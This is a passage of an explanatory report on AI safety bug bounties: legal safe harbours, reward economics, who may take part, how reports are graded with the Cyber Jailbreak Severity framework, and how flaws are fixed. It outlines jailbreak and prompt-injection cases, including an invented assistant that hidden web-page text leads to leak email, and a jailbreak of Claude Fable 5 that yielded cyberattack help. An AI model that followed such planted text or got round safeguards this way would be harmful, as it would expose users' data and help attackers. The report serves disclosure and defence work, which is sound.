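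No safe harbour clause would have settled how important the finding was for national security. Anthropic also told federal officials about the access, and a safe harbour should allow such disclosures. Telling the authorities about an intrusion is different from asking them to prosecute the intruder, but HackerOne's promise not to "report you" does not clearly distinguish between the two.

The accounts from late October do not mention a lawsuit. If Anthropic wanted to sue, it would decide under its own policy whether Cathedral had acted in good faith. Even if that decision were right, other researchers would notice that the company had judged its own complaint.

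### State laws that leave researchers out

Legislation could protect researchers without relying on a company's goodwill, but American states have so far written their AI laws for other purposes. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four had become law by 24 August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten contained a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses an advanced model.

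The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, but create no new offence for researchers. Disclose.io is concerned that developers will respond by refusing more requests that look like hacking, including those from people who have permission to test a system. A Michigan bill, for example, refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and makes no exception for authorised access.

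Disclose.io presents this as a prediction about how companies will behave. The thresholds are also very high. Michigan's bill covers more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and California's law sets the threshold for deaths or serious injuries at more than 50. An ordinary security test causes nothing close to that much harm. Disclose.io replies that developers cannot tell in advance which request will lead to a disaster, so they will restrict the capability that could cause one. That seems plausible, but developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed, so it is hard to know how much the laws add.

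Connecticut's law is the most careful. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. An authorised test is therefore not among the cyberattack risks that a developer must plan for, but the law doesn't stop the developer from blocking the test or banning the tester. To protect researchers, a state could add a sentence forbidding developers to treat a test as misuse if the tester can show that it was authorised.

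### A checklist for a sound clause

A company drafting a safe harbour, or a researcher deciding whether to rely on one, can check it against these points:

- The company calls good-faith research authorised, and names the laws it has in mind without limiting the permission to them. GitHub names the CFAA, the DMCA and California's computer-crime law, and adds "other applicable computer use laws".
- The clause covers harmful and unintended model behaviour as well as security vulnerabilities. It also protects people who report a jailbreak by email because the bounty excludes it.
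- The company waives any terms that conflict with the research, as IBM does for security testing, and gives up its own claims for bypassing technical locks.
- Accidental breaches do not end the protection if the researcher stops and reports them. GitHub's promise covers "accidental or good faith violations".
- Protection starts when the testing starts and includes tests that find nothing.
- The company will not close an account for permitted research. If its automatic filters do so anyway, a person reviews the ban by a stated deadline and restores the account if the research was permitted.
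- Someone outside the company decides disputes about good faith, and the clause names that person or body.
- Later changes to the policy do not affect research that someone has already done.
- The company lists the suppliers that have agreed to testing, and lets researchers warn a supplier whose product has the flaw.
- The rules state how much data a researcher may take as proof, and what records to keep when AI agents do the testing.
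- The company will confirm in writing that it authorised the research if a third party sues or a prosecutor asks.
- The clause warns researchers about content that is illegal to possess, and tells them how to report a suspected flaw without generating any.

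## Setting rewards and choosing who may take part

A safe harbour makes testing less risky, but researchers still need a reason to spend time on another company's product. Developers mostly advertise financial rewards, though money influences what researchers do less than the size of those rewards suggests.

### What researchers want

OpenAI's first bounty programme attracted many researchers but paid out little in its first two months. By mid-June 2023, over 4,500 researchers had signed up and OpenAI had accepted 50 vulnerabilities, paying an average of about $786 each, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. The total was about $39,000, or less than $9 for each person who signed up, and at most about 1% of them can have earned anything. Signing up takes minutes, so many of them may never have run a test. Those who did test either overestimated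 their chances or wanted something besides money.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* observes that many people already look for safety flaws and post them on Twitter for their own entertainment. Others want credit, which helps them find work. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays for universal jailbreaks, may say publicly that Anthropic selected them, but they need its consent to describe any jailbreak they found. Without that consent, they can put the programme on a CV but can't show an employer what they did there. Academics lose more, because their careers depend on publishing. A doctoral student might sensibly choose an unpaid channel that allows them to publish over a programme that restricts publication and offers a small chance of a large prize.

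Access to models is another attraction. Anthropic gives accepted participants free use of a model with the same safeguards as its most advanced public one, for authorised testing only. Participants in the programmes described in Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) could attack safeguards that the company had not yet released. Grants can pay for longer projects, but OpenAI had reviewed over a thousand applications for its cybersecurity grants and funded 28, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). It then added small grants of credits for using its models, as ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported.

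Security firms may be hoping for a contract, which can be worth far more than a bounty. Publicity helps to win contracts, so a firm that wants one has reason to make its findings sound as serious as possible. On 2 November 2026, a few weeks after Cathedral's dispute with Anthropic became public, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would help to test its defences. The two companies may have been talking for months, and there is no public evidence that the intrusion at Anthropic won Cathedral the work, but other start-ups will still notice that the announcement came soon after the dispute.

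People who mainly want to prevent harm need to know that the developer has acted on their report. In *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, Parsons (2026) recommends recognising excellent findings and communicating promptly and openly about delays and decisions. Parsons works for Intigriti, which sells bounty programmes, but following this advice would cost a developer much less than offering higher prizes.

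### Whether higher rewards bring more reports

The studies of how reward size affects reporting cover ordinary software. *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used HackerOne data to estimate that a 10% rise in rewards would bring the median programme only 1% to 2% more valid reports, a price elasticity of supply between 0.1 and 0.2.

The average HackerOne programme in Walshe and Simpson's data received 156 valid reports a year for about $84,000. Doubling every reward would bring in about 23 more reports if the elasticity is 0.2, and about 11 more if it is 0.1. But the company would also pay double for the 156 reports it was already getting, so each additional report would cost between about $4,700 and $8,600, compared with the previous average of $540. This calculation is rough because it applies the elasticity estimate to a change as large as a doubling, but it is a reason not to raise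 all rewards at once.

Raising only the top rewards may work better. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Serena Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied Google's decision in July 2024 to raise its security rewards, by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. Google then received more high-value reports, some from experienced participants who had changed what they worked on and some from skilled researchers new to the programme.

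These results are compatible because a count of valid reports doesn't reflect how serious each flaw is. If a researcher looks for one serious flaw instead of five minor ones, the count falls, even if the developer is better off.

OpenAI's reward increase of November 2026 will test how researchers respond to higher pay. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of its security reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. At Sridhar and Ng's elasticities, a fourfold rise would bring only 15% to 32% more valid reports. OpenAI could still gain a good deal if researchers turned to more serious flaws, as those in Google's programme did.

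It is harder to predict how people who find jailbreaks would respond to a higher prize. Few people have the skills, so at first it might mostly move the same specialists from one developer to another. Over several years, it might persuade more people to learn. Parsons concedes that nobody has yet established benchmarks for the supply of these skills or demand for them.

### What developers offer

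Advertised maximums are hard to compare because the tasks differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered its full prize to the first person whose single prompt made the model answer all ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was offering the same top prize for five biology questions, and in July it doubled that prize (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic offers its maximum for each novel universal jailbreak, so a second finder with a different technique can still earn a large sum. The amount Anthropic pays depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

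Google adjusts its rewards for report quality, and a good report can raise the maximum by half, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. OpenAI's security programme now has a similar quality bonus and a five-tier loyalty scheme that gives larger bonuses to researchers at higher tiers.

| Date | Programme | Highest advertised reward | Who may take part |
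|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | OpenAI, security | $20,000 | Anyone |
| August 2024 | Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | $15,000 | Invited researchers; others could apply |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, security (ITPro) | $100,000 | Anyone |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | Invited researchers; others could apply |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, biology and chemistry | $25,000 | Vetted researchers under an NDA |
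| October 2025 | Google, AI products (Infosecurity Magazine) | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Anyone |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, AI safety (SecurityWeek) | $7,500 | Anyone |
| By May 2026 | Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted applicants under an NDA |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, biology | $50,000, up from $25,000 | Accepted applicants under an NDA |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, security (Pogorelec) | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone |

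A higher reward is poor evidence that a developer's safeguards have improved. Anthropic's top reward for a universal jailbreak more than doubled in under two years. Rewards could rise like this because jailbreaks have become harder to find, because developers are competing for the same few specialists, or because more capable models have made each jailbreak more dangerous.

In March 2026, OpenAI's maximum reward for a security flaw was 13 times its maximum for a safety flaw. This gap fits the commercial incentives described earlier. It also affects how people describe their findings, since someone who makes an assistant leak email has good reason to call it a security flaw.

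### What they pay

OpenAI's awards have usually been a tiny fraction of the maximum. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* that most awards on the first day were between $200 and $300, although one was $6,500. The best record for the days after the safety programme's launch is Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, which took the figures for both programmes from Bugcrowd.

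| Date | OpenAI programme | Awards to date | Average award | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day, April 2023 (Pringle) | Security | 14 | $1,287.50 | $20,000 |
| Mid-June 2023 (The Record) | Security | 50 | about $786 | $20,000 |
| Late March 2026 (Quinn) | Security | 417 | $590.95 over three months | $100,000 |
| Late March 2026 (Quinn) | Safety | 2 | $500 | $7,500 |
| By early June 2026 (*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*) | Safety | 6 | $250 over three months | $7,500 |

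The security maximum rose fivefold in March 2025, but a year later the typical award was smaller than in 2023. Perhaps the first researchers had already found the most serious flaws, leaving mostly minor ones. A three-month average can also exclude a large award made just before the period began. The November 2026 increase should raise the average because it applies to ordinary findings as well as exceptional ones.

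OpenAI probably made its first two safety awards while it was running the programme privately. The Forum post dates the programme from July 2025, but OpenAI did not announce it until March 2026. If OpenAI had made those two awards after the announcement, they would have raised the three-month average in the post above $250, the minimum award. If they were made earlier, the six awards totalled about $2,000. Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products by October 2025, though over a longer period and for a wider range of products.

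*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* offers three possible explanations for why OpenAI's programme has made so few awards. The one it presents as most likely is that OpenAI's systems are already robust. The others are that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI is interpreting its rules narrowly to save money.

The first explanation is less convincing because the programme covers prompt injection, which is hard to eliminate. The second fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that many AI researchers did not know about existing reporting routes. The third is weak as an argument about money, because paying the maximum for all six reports would have cost OpenAI $45,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size. Saving staff time or avoiding embarrassment would be a better reason for strictness.

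Other possible explanations are less sinister. The 50% threshold and the exclusion of jailbreaks rule out many findings before anyone submits them. OpenAI may also have transferred some of the best reports to the security programme, which would then have counted them. A skilled tester who can earn up to $100,000 for a security flaw may not bother looking for flaws that pay at most $7,500.

Award sizes don't help to choose between these explanations, since a robust product and a strict judge would both lead to small payments. The number of submissions and the reasons for rejection would help more. If OpenAI paid six of 20 people who reported something, the programme needs publicity, but if it paid six of 600, either the rules are confusing or the judging is harsh.

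### What a prize is worth to one researcher

Suppose that a researcher is thinking of spending 40 hours on OpenAI's biology programme. The $50,000 prize is real, but the probabilities here are invented. The researcher has a 2% chance of finding a prompt that works, and OpenAI has a 70% chance of accepting it as the first valid one. The expected return is

$50,000 × 0.02 × 0.70 = $700,

or $17.50 an hour. The table shows what happens when one or two of the terms change. All the figures in it except the prize are again invented.

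| Situation | Expected return | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $700 | $17.50 |
| OpenAI accepts only 40% of working prompts | $400 | $10.00 |
| Clear rules raise acceptance to 95% | $950 | $23.75 |
| Clear rules also save ten hours of work | $950 | $31.67 |
| A 10% chance of a partial success worth $5,000, with 70% acceptance, is added | $1,050 | $26.25 |
| A 1% chance of a $100,000 legal bill is added | −$300 | −$7.50 |

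Clear rules make a researcher less likely to submit something that OpenAI will reject, and let the researcher abandon an ineligible idea on the first day instead of the fourth. OpenAI could achieve this by writing better rules, without spending more on prizes.

Partial awards add $350 to the researcher's expected return, but they have a bigger effect on the chance of earning anything, which rises from 1.4% to 8.4%. The researcher can make this calculation only if they know what a partial success pays. OpenAI says it may grant smaller awards at its discretion, and Anthropic uses an internal rubric for its sliding scale. A published scale would attract more people than an unpublished one with the same average payment, because many would count an unknown sum as close to zero.

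The legal risk has the largest effect, and OpenAI would have to raise the prize by about $71,000 to offset it. A developer with a weak safe harbour may therefore get more for its money by improving the legal terms than by raising the prize.

An average also doesn't show how rarely anyone wins. With a 1.4% chance each time, a researcher would need about 49 attempts to have an even chance of winning at least once. At 40 hours each, that is roughly a year of full-time work. Few people can afford to do this for a living, so those who take part mostly have another income, enjoy the work or think that they are much better than average. Some of them are much better, and an expert with a 20% chance of success could expect to earn $7,000 per attempt, or $175 an hour.

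Figures from a real contest are of the same order. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions and that four teams shared $55,000. This is an average of about $162 and 885 interactions per participant. If each interaction took one minute, which is a guess, the average participant worked about 15 hours and earned $11 an hour.

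In another test, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Consultants charging $100 an hour would have billed at least $300,000 for that time. A developer that offers a prize can get a lot of testing cheaply because it pays nothing for failed attempts.

But failed attempts are valuable to a developer that wants to claim its safeguards are strong. It could pay for them with a modest fee for a complete log of what the researcher tried. A $1,000 fee would raise the return in the first example from $17.50 to $42.50 an hour, and 50 such fees would cost as much as one full prize. The fee would also attract people who wanted the money but did not intend to try hard, so the developer would have to choose participants with some care.

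### Open or vetted entry

Parsons describes two arrangements on bounty platforms that fall between fully public and invitation-only programmes. A registered programme is visible only to researchers with an account on the platform, and can require an identity check. An application programme shows researchers limited information until the company accepts them.

Open entry brings in people the developer would not have thought to invite. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a vetted programme has 50 participants with a 2% chance each of finding a universal jailbreak, and an open one has 1,000 participants with a 0.2% chance each. If they work independently, the vetted group has a 64% chance of finding at least one and the open group an 86% chance. The real difference may be larger, because people with similar training tend to try similar things, and inviting more experts won't help if they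 all overlook the same weakness.

The open group also creates more work. If 300 of its members each send one invalid report that takes an hour to read, one person needs nearly eight working weeks to read them all. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for inviting participants in both 2024 and 2025, saying it wanted to give timely feedback. In 2024 it planned to open the programme more broadly later. By May 2026 it was accepting applications all year round but still chose who could join.

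AI-written reports have made the problem worse. In July 2026, GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one after receiving large numbers of them (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Platforms are also checking identities earlier. According to Parsons's employer, Intigriti, researchers used to prove their identity before they were paid, and must now do so before submitting a report to a programme that offers money. This should discourage people who send hundreds of reports under different names, but it will also discourage honest researchers who want to stay anonymous because they fear a lawsuit.

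The danger of spreading harmful material is a stronger argument for vetting when a programme gives participants something they could not otherwise get, such as a set of dangerous questions, an unreleased system or an account that will not be banned. Anthropic's current programme provides both a question set and special access, so Anthropic has good reason to check who receives them. A developer that only wants reports of jailbreaks on its public chatbot has less reason to vet, because anyone with an account can already attack the chatbot and offering a prize gives would-be attackers little that is new.

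Vetting limits the number of people who might leak a working jailbreak and gives the developer someone to hold responsible if one of them does, but it can't guarantee that an accepted participant won't leak one.

Private programmes are less independent because the company chooses who takes part. OpenAI, for example, asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and then decides who may test its safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has turned away its critics. Even a company that does not mean to exclude them will tend to pick people whose backgrounds it recognises. Parsons adds that many researchers develop their skills in public programmes, so a field with only private ones may run short of experts.

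*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests a way for people without a track record to qualify. Applicants would sign an NDA, try out their ideas in a test environment with no sensitive information, and explain how their strategy changed. A language model might grade the attempts to save staff time. Applicants could probably learn to write whatever the model scores highly, so staff should at least check the borderline cases and a sample of the rest.

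Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has suggested a hybrid, in which anyone can take part but trusted testers get extra access. For jailbreaks, a developer could run an open round in which the model's safeguards protect a harmless secret, such as an invented recipe. Entrants could prove their skill without seeing dangerous material, and the best would then move on to the real biology questions.

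### How prizes change what people look for and report

Anthropic's 2024 bounty covered cyberattacks as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current one focuses mainly on biological threats. OpenAI dropped chemistry questions between 2025 and 2026. Biology may well deserve the most attention, but researchers tend to work on what pays. If the largest prizes are all for biology, a developer will learn less about its other safeguards, and a lack of reports about chemical weapons will be weak evidence that its safeguards against them work.

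Within a single programme, a prize that depends on five set questions gives participants reason to find a prompt that works on those five, whether or not it works on a sixth. A developer can guard against this by testing each winning prompt on questions it has not disclosed. It should say beforehand whether failing the hidden questions reduces the award, or researchers will expect fewer submissions to be accepted.

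Prizes can also lead people to delay their reports. Suppose a participant has a prompt that answers four of the five questions and thinks there is a 30% chance of solving the fifth before anyone else does. If we ignore the risk of rejection, the expected value of waiting is 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000. A participant who cares only about money will report the partial success now only if the award for it is more than that. Since the partial award is discretionary, the participant has to guess its size, and the developer's model stays exposed while the report is withheld. If the developer promised $20,000 for four questions, the participant would do better to report at once.

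Expecting rewards to rise gives people another reason to delay reporting. Someone who found a universal jailbreak in June 2026 and expected the July increase could have gained $25,000 by waiting a few weeks, at the risk that somebody else would report it first. OpenAI handled this problem sensibly when it raised its security rewards that November. According to Pogorelec, it applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting an award and paid the difference on awards made in the previous 30 days. Researchers who had reported promptly in those weeks therefore lost nothing. Someone who expects an increase in six months still has a reason to wait, but a longer period of back pay would weaken it.

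## Receiving, grading and fixing reports

Once a researcher has submitted a report, the developer's staff acknowledge it, reproduce the flaw, check for duplicates, grade the severity, assign the report to a team, fix the flaw, retest and tell the researcher what happened. Software companies have followed these steps for decades, but several are harder with an AI model. In 2026, so many AI-written reports arrived that even the first reading took a lot of staff time.

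### From the inbox to the right team

An acknowledgement can be automatic as long as a person follows it up. Barton-Cooper, who received only an automated reply from xAI, could not tell whether anyone had read the report. A developer could include a reference number and a date for the first human reply in the automatic message with almost no effort.

Staff then try to reproduce the flaw, which may take several attempts because some attacks work only part of the time. In the invented case of the assistant that leaks an email, the attack works about 65% of the time, so staff who stop after two failed attempts will wrongly reject about 12% of such reports (0.35<sup>2</sup>). Before rejecting a report, staff should send the researcher the settings they used and the results they got, because their test may have differed slightly from the researcher's.

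Duplicate reports are hard to recognise because there is no faulty line of code to compare. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that a reporting system could fill up with reports that differed only slightly in prompt or output. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports instead of their exact wording. That would find likely duplicates, but two similar prompts may still exploit different weaknesses, one in the model's training and the other in a filter. A better test is whether one fix stops both. Staff can't run that test until they have a fix, so they should keep the later reports open and use them to test the fix.

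Several teams could handle the report of the leaked email, including security, privacy and the people who built the assistant. The report can easily get lost if nobody is responsible for it while these teams discuss it. One named person should stay responsible for it until another team accepts it.

### What an AI report has to record

AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need more than the version number and the steps to reproduce a bug, which are often enough for a program installed on a computer. "Claude", for example, could mean any of several models and versions, with or without extended thinking, on Anthropic's website, through its API (the interface that other software uses) or inside another company's product, such as Cursor. Most reporting systems collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box.

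The table applies these needs to the leaked email.

| What to record | Why staff need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The developer may have changed the model since the test | The version, or the exact date and time if the product doesn't display one |
| Access route | Different routes may have different filters | The browser assistant, not the API |
| Mode and settings | Memory, connected tools and extended thinking can change the result | Mailbox connected; no confirmation before sending |
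| Location | Products and legal duties vary by country | The country where the researcher ran the test |
| Session identifier | Staff can find the test in their logs | Links to the 13 sessions with leaks |
| Attempts and successes | One success may be a fluke | 13 leaks in 20 attempts |
| Full inputs and outputs | Small changes in wording can change the result | The web page, the made-up emails and the message sent |
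| Publication | An attack that is already public is more urgent | Not yet published |

Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the researcher had already published the flaw or planned to, although the people who receive reports consider this critical for deciding which ones to handle first.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) to collect these details once and send them to everyone who needs them. They presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

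FLARE-AI's designers first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies such as CERT/CC and CISA, and organisations that catalogue AI failures. Only three let people report anonymously. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields, while the form for ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Longer forms did not always collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's form covered 11 of the kinds on the designers' checklist, while the AI Incident Database's 19 fields covered nine. FLARE-AI covers 22, more than any other system, but its designers also wrote the checklist.

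Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers. Some security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. People who file reports wanted a short form, and people who receive them wanted more detail. The survey and the consultation identified five problems, and FLARE-AI has an answer to each:

- Researchers often don't know where to report a flaw. The website lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each.
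- Organisations accept different kinds of flaw and classify them differently. FLARE-AI accepts all kinds, with one exception for illegal content.
- Forms leave out details that staff need. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and people see only those relevant to their case.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on. A researcher can address one FLARE-AI report to several developers, security bodies and databases.
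- Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess. FLARE-AI stops such reports at the start and directs people to the authorities.

The form has eight steps. In the first, the reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The first two answers determine which of four types of report it is. For example, a flaw that has caused no harm but that someone could exploit maliciously goes into a vulnerability report. In the second step, the reporter identifies the affected system and can add contact details. In later steps, the reporter enters the impact, a description, evidence and any plans to publish. In the last, the reporter downloads the report and chooses recipients from a list that FLARE-AI has partly filled in. The report is in a format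 that recipients' software can read and sort.

FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so attackers cannot break into it and steal a collection of reports on unfixed flaws. But without a central record, it is harder to find out later which reports led to a fix.

The rule on illegal images has a similar drawback. Child-safety experts had recommended two reports, one with the evidence for the authorities and another for FLARE-AI that named the model but contained no illegal material. The designers instead chose to block all reports about such images. This is safer for the reporter, but the developer may not learn of the flaw in its image generator unless the authorities tell it.

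When FLARE-AI opened to the public on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Some reports can go to CERT/CC's case-handling system, where specialists review each one and may contact the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Neither the research paper nor these announcements give the number of reports received or flaws fixed. The trials with security researchers helped the designers remove confusing terms, but they did not measure whether developers fix flaws faster.

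Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more. If all the routes worked, FLARE-AI could save most of that time, including for people who send worthless reports. If each recipient spends half an hour on an invalid report, sending it to 12 organisations instead of one raises the total time recipients spend on it from half an hour to six hours.

### Developers grade reports against themselves

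The severity grade determines how quickly staff act and often how much the researcher earns. The developer usually sets it, although a high grade may cost the company money and embarrass it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers use rubrics that researchers cannot see, and that a flaw in one company's top category might hardly interest another. In the experience of Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for a fix and do not guarantee action. FAR.AI has its own bias, since testers gain standing from finding serious flaws. An outside grader would help with both biases.

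A low grade can also harm the developer. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the weakness and take the model offline, so the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic then withdrew the model from the public altogether. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the jailbreak as narrow. The company and the government had no shared scale for agreeing on how serious it was.

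### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

That summer Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, when it made Fable 5 available again. It developed the draft with companies in Project Glasswing, its security initiative. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among them. Graders score a jailbreak on four dimensions:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or for output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
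- *Breadth* is how many different targets and kinds of attack the technique works for. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

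The sum gives a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unfixed flaw. This rule stops a developer from lowering a high grade after calculating it, but the developer can still give low scores on the four dimensions to begin with.

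Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same result is CJS-0. This is reasonable, but graders should be careful about what they count as an existing tool. If the same jailbreak works on two rival models, each company could count the other's model as an existing tool and conclude that attackers have gained nothing.

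Discoverability is more useful for deciding how fast to act than how much to pay. A jailbreak already on social media needs a quicker response than one known only to a discreet researcher. But if a developer tied rewards to the total score, it would pay less for techniques that were hard to find and that the finder had kept quiet. Anthropic's cyber channel pays nothing, so the problem has not arisen there, but anyone who adapts the framework for a bounty should leave out discoverability when setting rewards.

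The named partners are all large technology companies that have their own AI models, so they may one day have to grade themselves on this scale. Anthropic has asked academics, civil society and governments for criticism. The draft covers only cyberattacks, and a version for biology would need different definitions of breadth and of a working attack.

### Published rubrics and outside appeals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with a grade could ask an independent expert to review it. The company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and it would have to count the decision in published statistics, so regularly overruling experts would damage its reputation.

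Appeals need not cost much. If an expert charged $1,000 to review a disputed jailbreak, the fee would be 2% of OpenAI's $50,000 biology prize. The developer could limit each researcher to a few failed appeals a year to discourage appeals of every rejection.

There are two reasons to keep detailed scoring rules secret, but neither justifies hiding a rubric's dimensions, its levels or what each level pays. If a biology rubric gave extra points for advice on one difficult step in making a weapon, attackers could learn which step to concentrate on. Researchers who know every scoring rule may also write their prompts to satisfy the rules instead of looking for the greatest danger. A developer can publish the dimensions, levels and payments with historical examples, as Anthropic did with Log4Shell, and keep the dangerous questions and model answers private. The appeal expert could read the private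 part under a confidentiality agreement.

### What counts as a fix

A developer can change the filters, the model, the product or a user's access. Changing the filters is often quickest. Many developers use classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. They can train a classifier on examples of the new jailbreak, or set it to block requests when it is less certain. Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. A larger margin catches more attacks but annoys more honest users. If a service handles ten million harmless requests a day, blocking another 0.2% of them means refusing 20,000 more a day.

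Retraining changes how the model itself responds, so it can still help when a filter misses an attack. It takes longer and can change unrelated behaviour, which staff then have to check.

Product restrictions remove an ability from a model or assistant. The assistant that leaked an email might have to ask before emailing a new address. For Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block work such as penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a client's systems with permission, until it has better ways to limit that work to people it trusts. Withdrawing the whole model, as happened in June, is the most drastic restriction.

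Closing an account stops one person from using the jailbreak, but anyone else who knows it can still use it. Closing the account is useful against a criminal who is attacking now, as long as the developer doesn't treat this as fixing the flaw or close the account of the researcher who reported it.

Because most of these fixes are partial, staff need to test more than the original attack. Suppose that after a filter update the hidden text on the web page fails in all 20 attempts, but seven of 20 reworded versions still make the assistant leak an email. An attacker can get round such a filter in minutes by rewording the text. Staff should also try the attack through every access route, since a filter on the website may not cover the API. They should run a sample of harmless requests to see how many the fix blocks, and repeat all these tests whenever the model changes, because a later update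 can bring the flaw back.

The researcher who found the flaw is often the best person to try variations of it, and should have the chance before staff close the report. In its final reply, the developer should give the grade and the reasons for it, what it changed, what risk remains and when the researcher may publish. It should also tell the researcher if it has decided not to fix the flaw.

### The flood of AI-written reports

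Google's programme for open-source software was in difficulty months before it paused. In March 2026, Google warned of a massive surge in AI-generated reports, including some of low-impact or nonexistent flaws, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). Google asked for stronger proof, such as a result that its own testing tools can reproduce, in a statement quoted by CSO Online. *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), the article that quotes it, described Google's response more broadly, as a refusal to accept AI-generated submissions.

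Even so, Google stopped taking most new reports to this programme on 1 October. Poireault reports that it still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, which could let an attacker tamper with the software before users receive it, and will process all reports submitted earlier. Google plans to redesign the programme and give an update in early 2027. Asking for more proof was evidently not enough, though Google had asked for it only in certain reward tiers.

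GitHub, which hosts software projects, first asked researchers to prepare a working demonstration before submitting a report, and later set different terms for them according to their record. From 27 July 2026, its public programme pays $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, while its private programme for proven researchers pays $1,000 and at least $30,000 (GitHub, 2026). Researchers qualify for the private programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. People without a good enough record on HackerOne can make up to four initial submissions to the public programme while they build one.

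GitHub's new public bug bounties are at most half the old ones at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). The gap between public and private rewards gives newcomers a reason to delay reporting serious flaws. Someone whose first report is a critical flaw earns $10,000 for it, but they would earn $30,000 or more if they qualified for the private programme with seven minor findings before reporting it. GitHub could remove this incentive by paying the private rate for the finding that qualifies someone.

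AI can also help people find real flaws faster than anyone can fix them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people who report flaws in open-source software, paused new submissions for this reason. HackerOne said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, which had relied on the bounty's money, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them. Better screening doesn't reduce a backlog of valid reports, so the developer needs more people to write fixes, or can pay outsiders to submit a fix with their report.

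### What a flood costs

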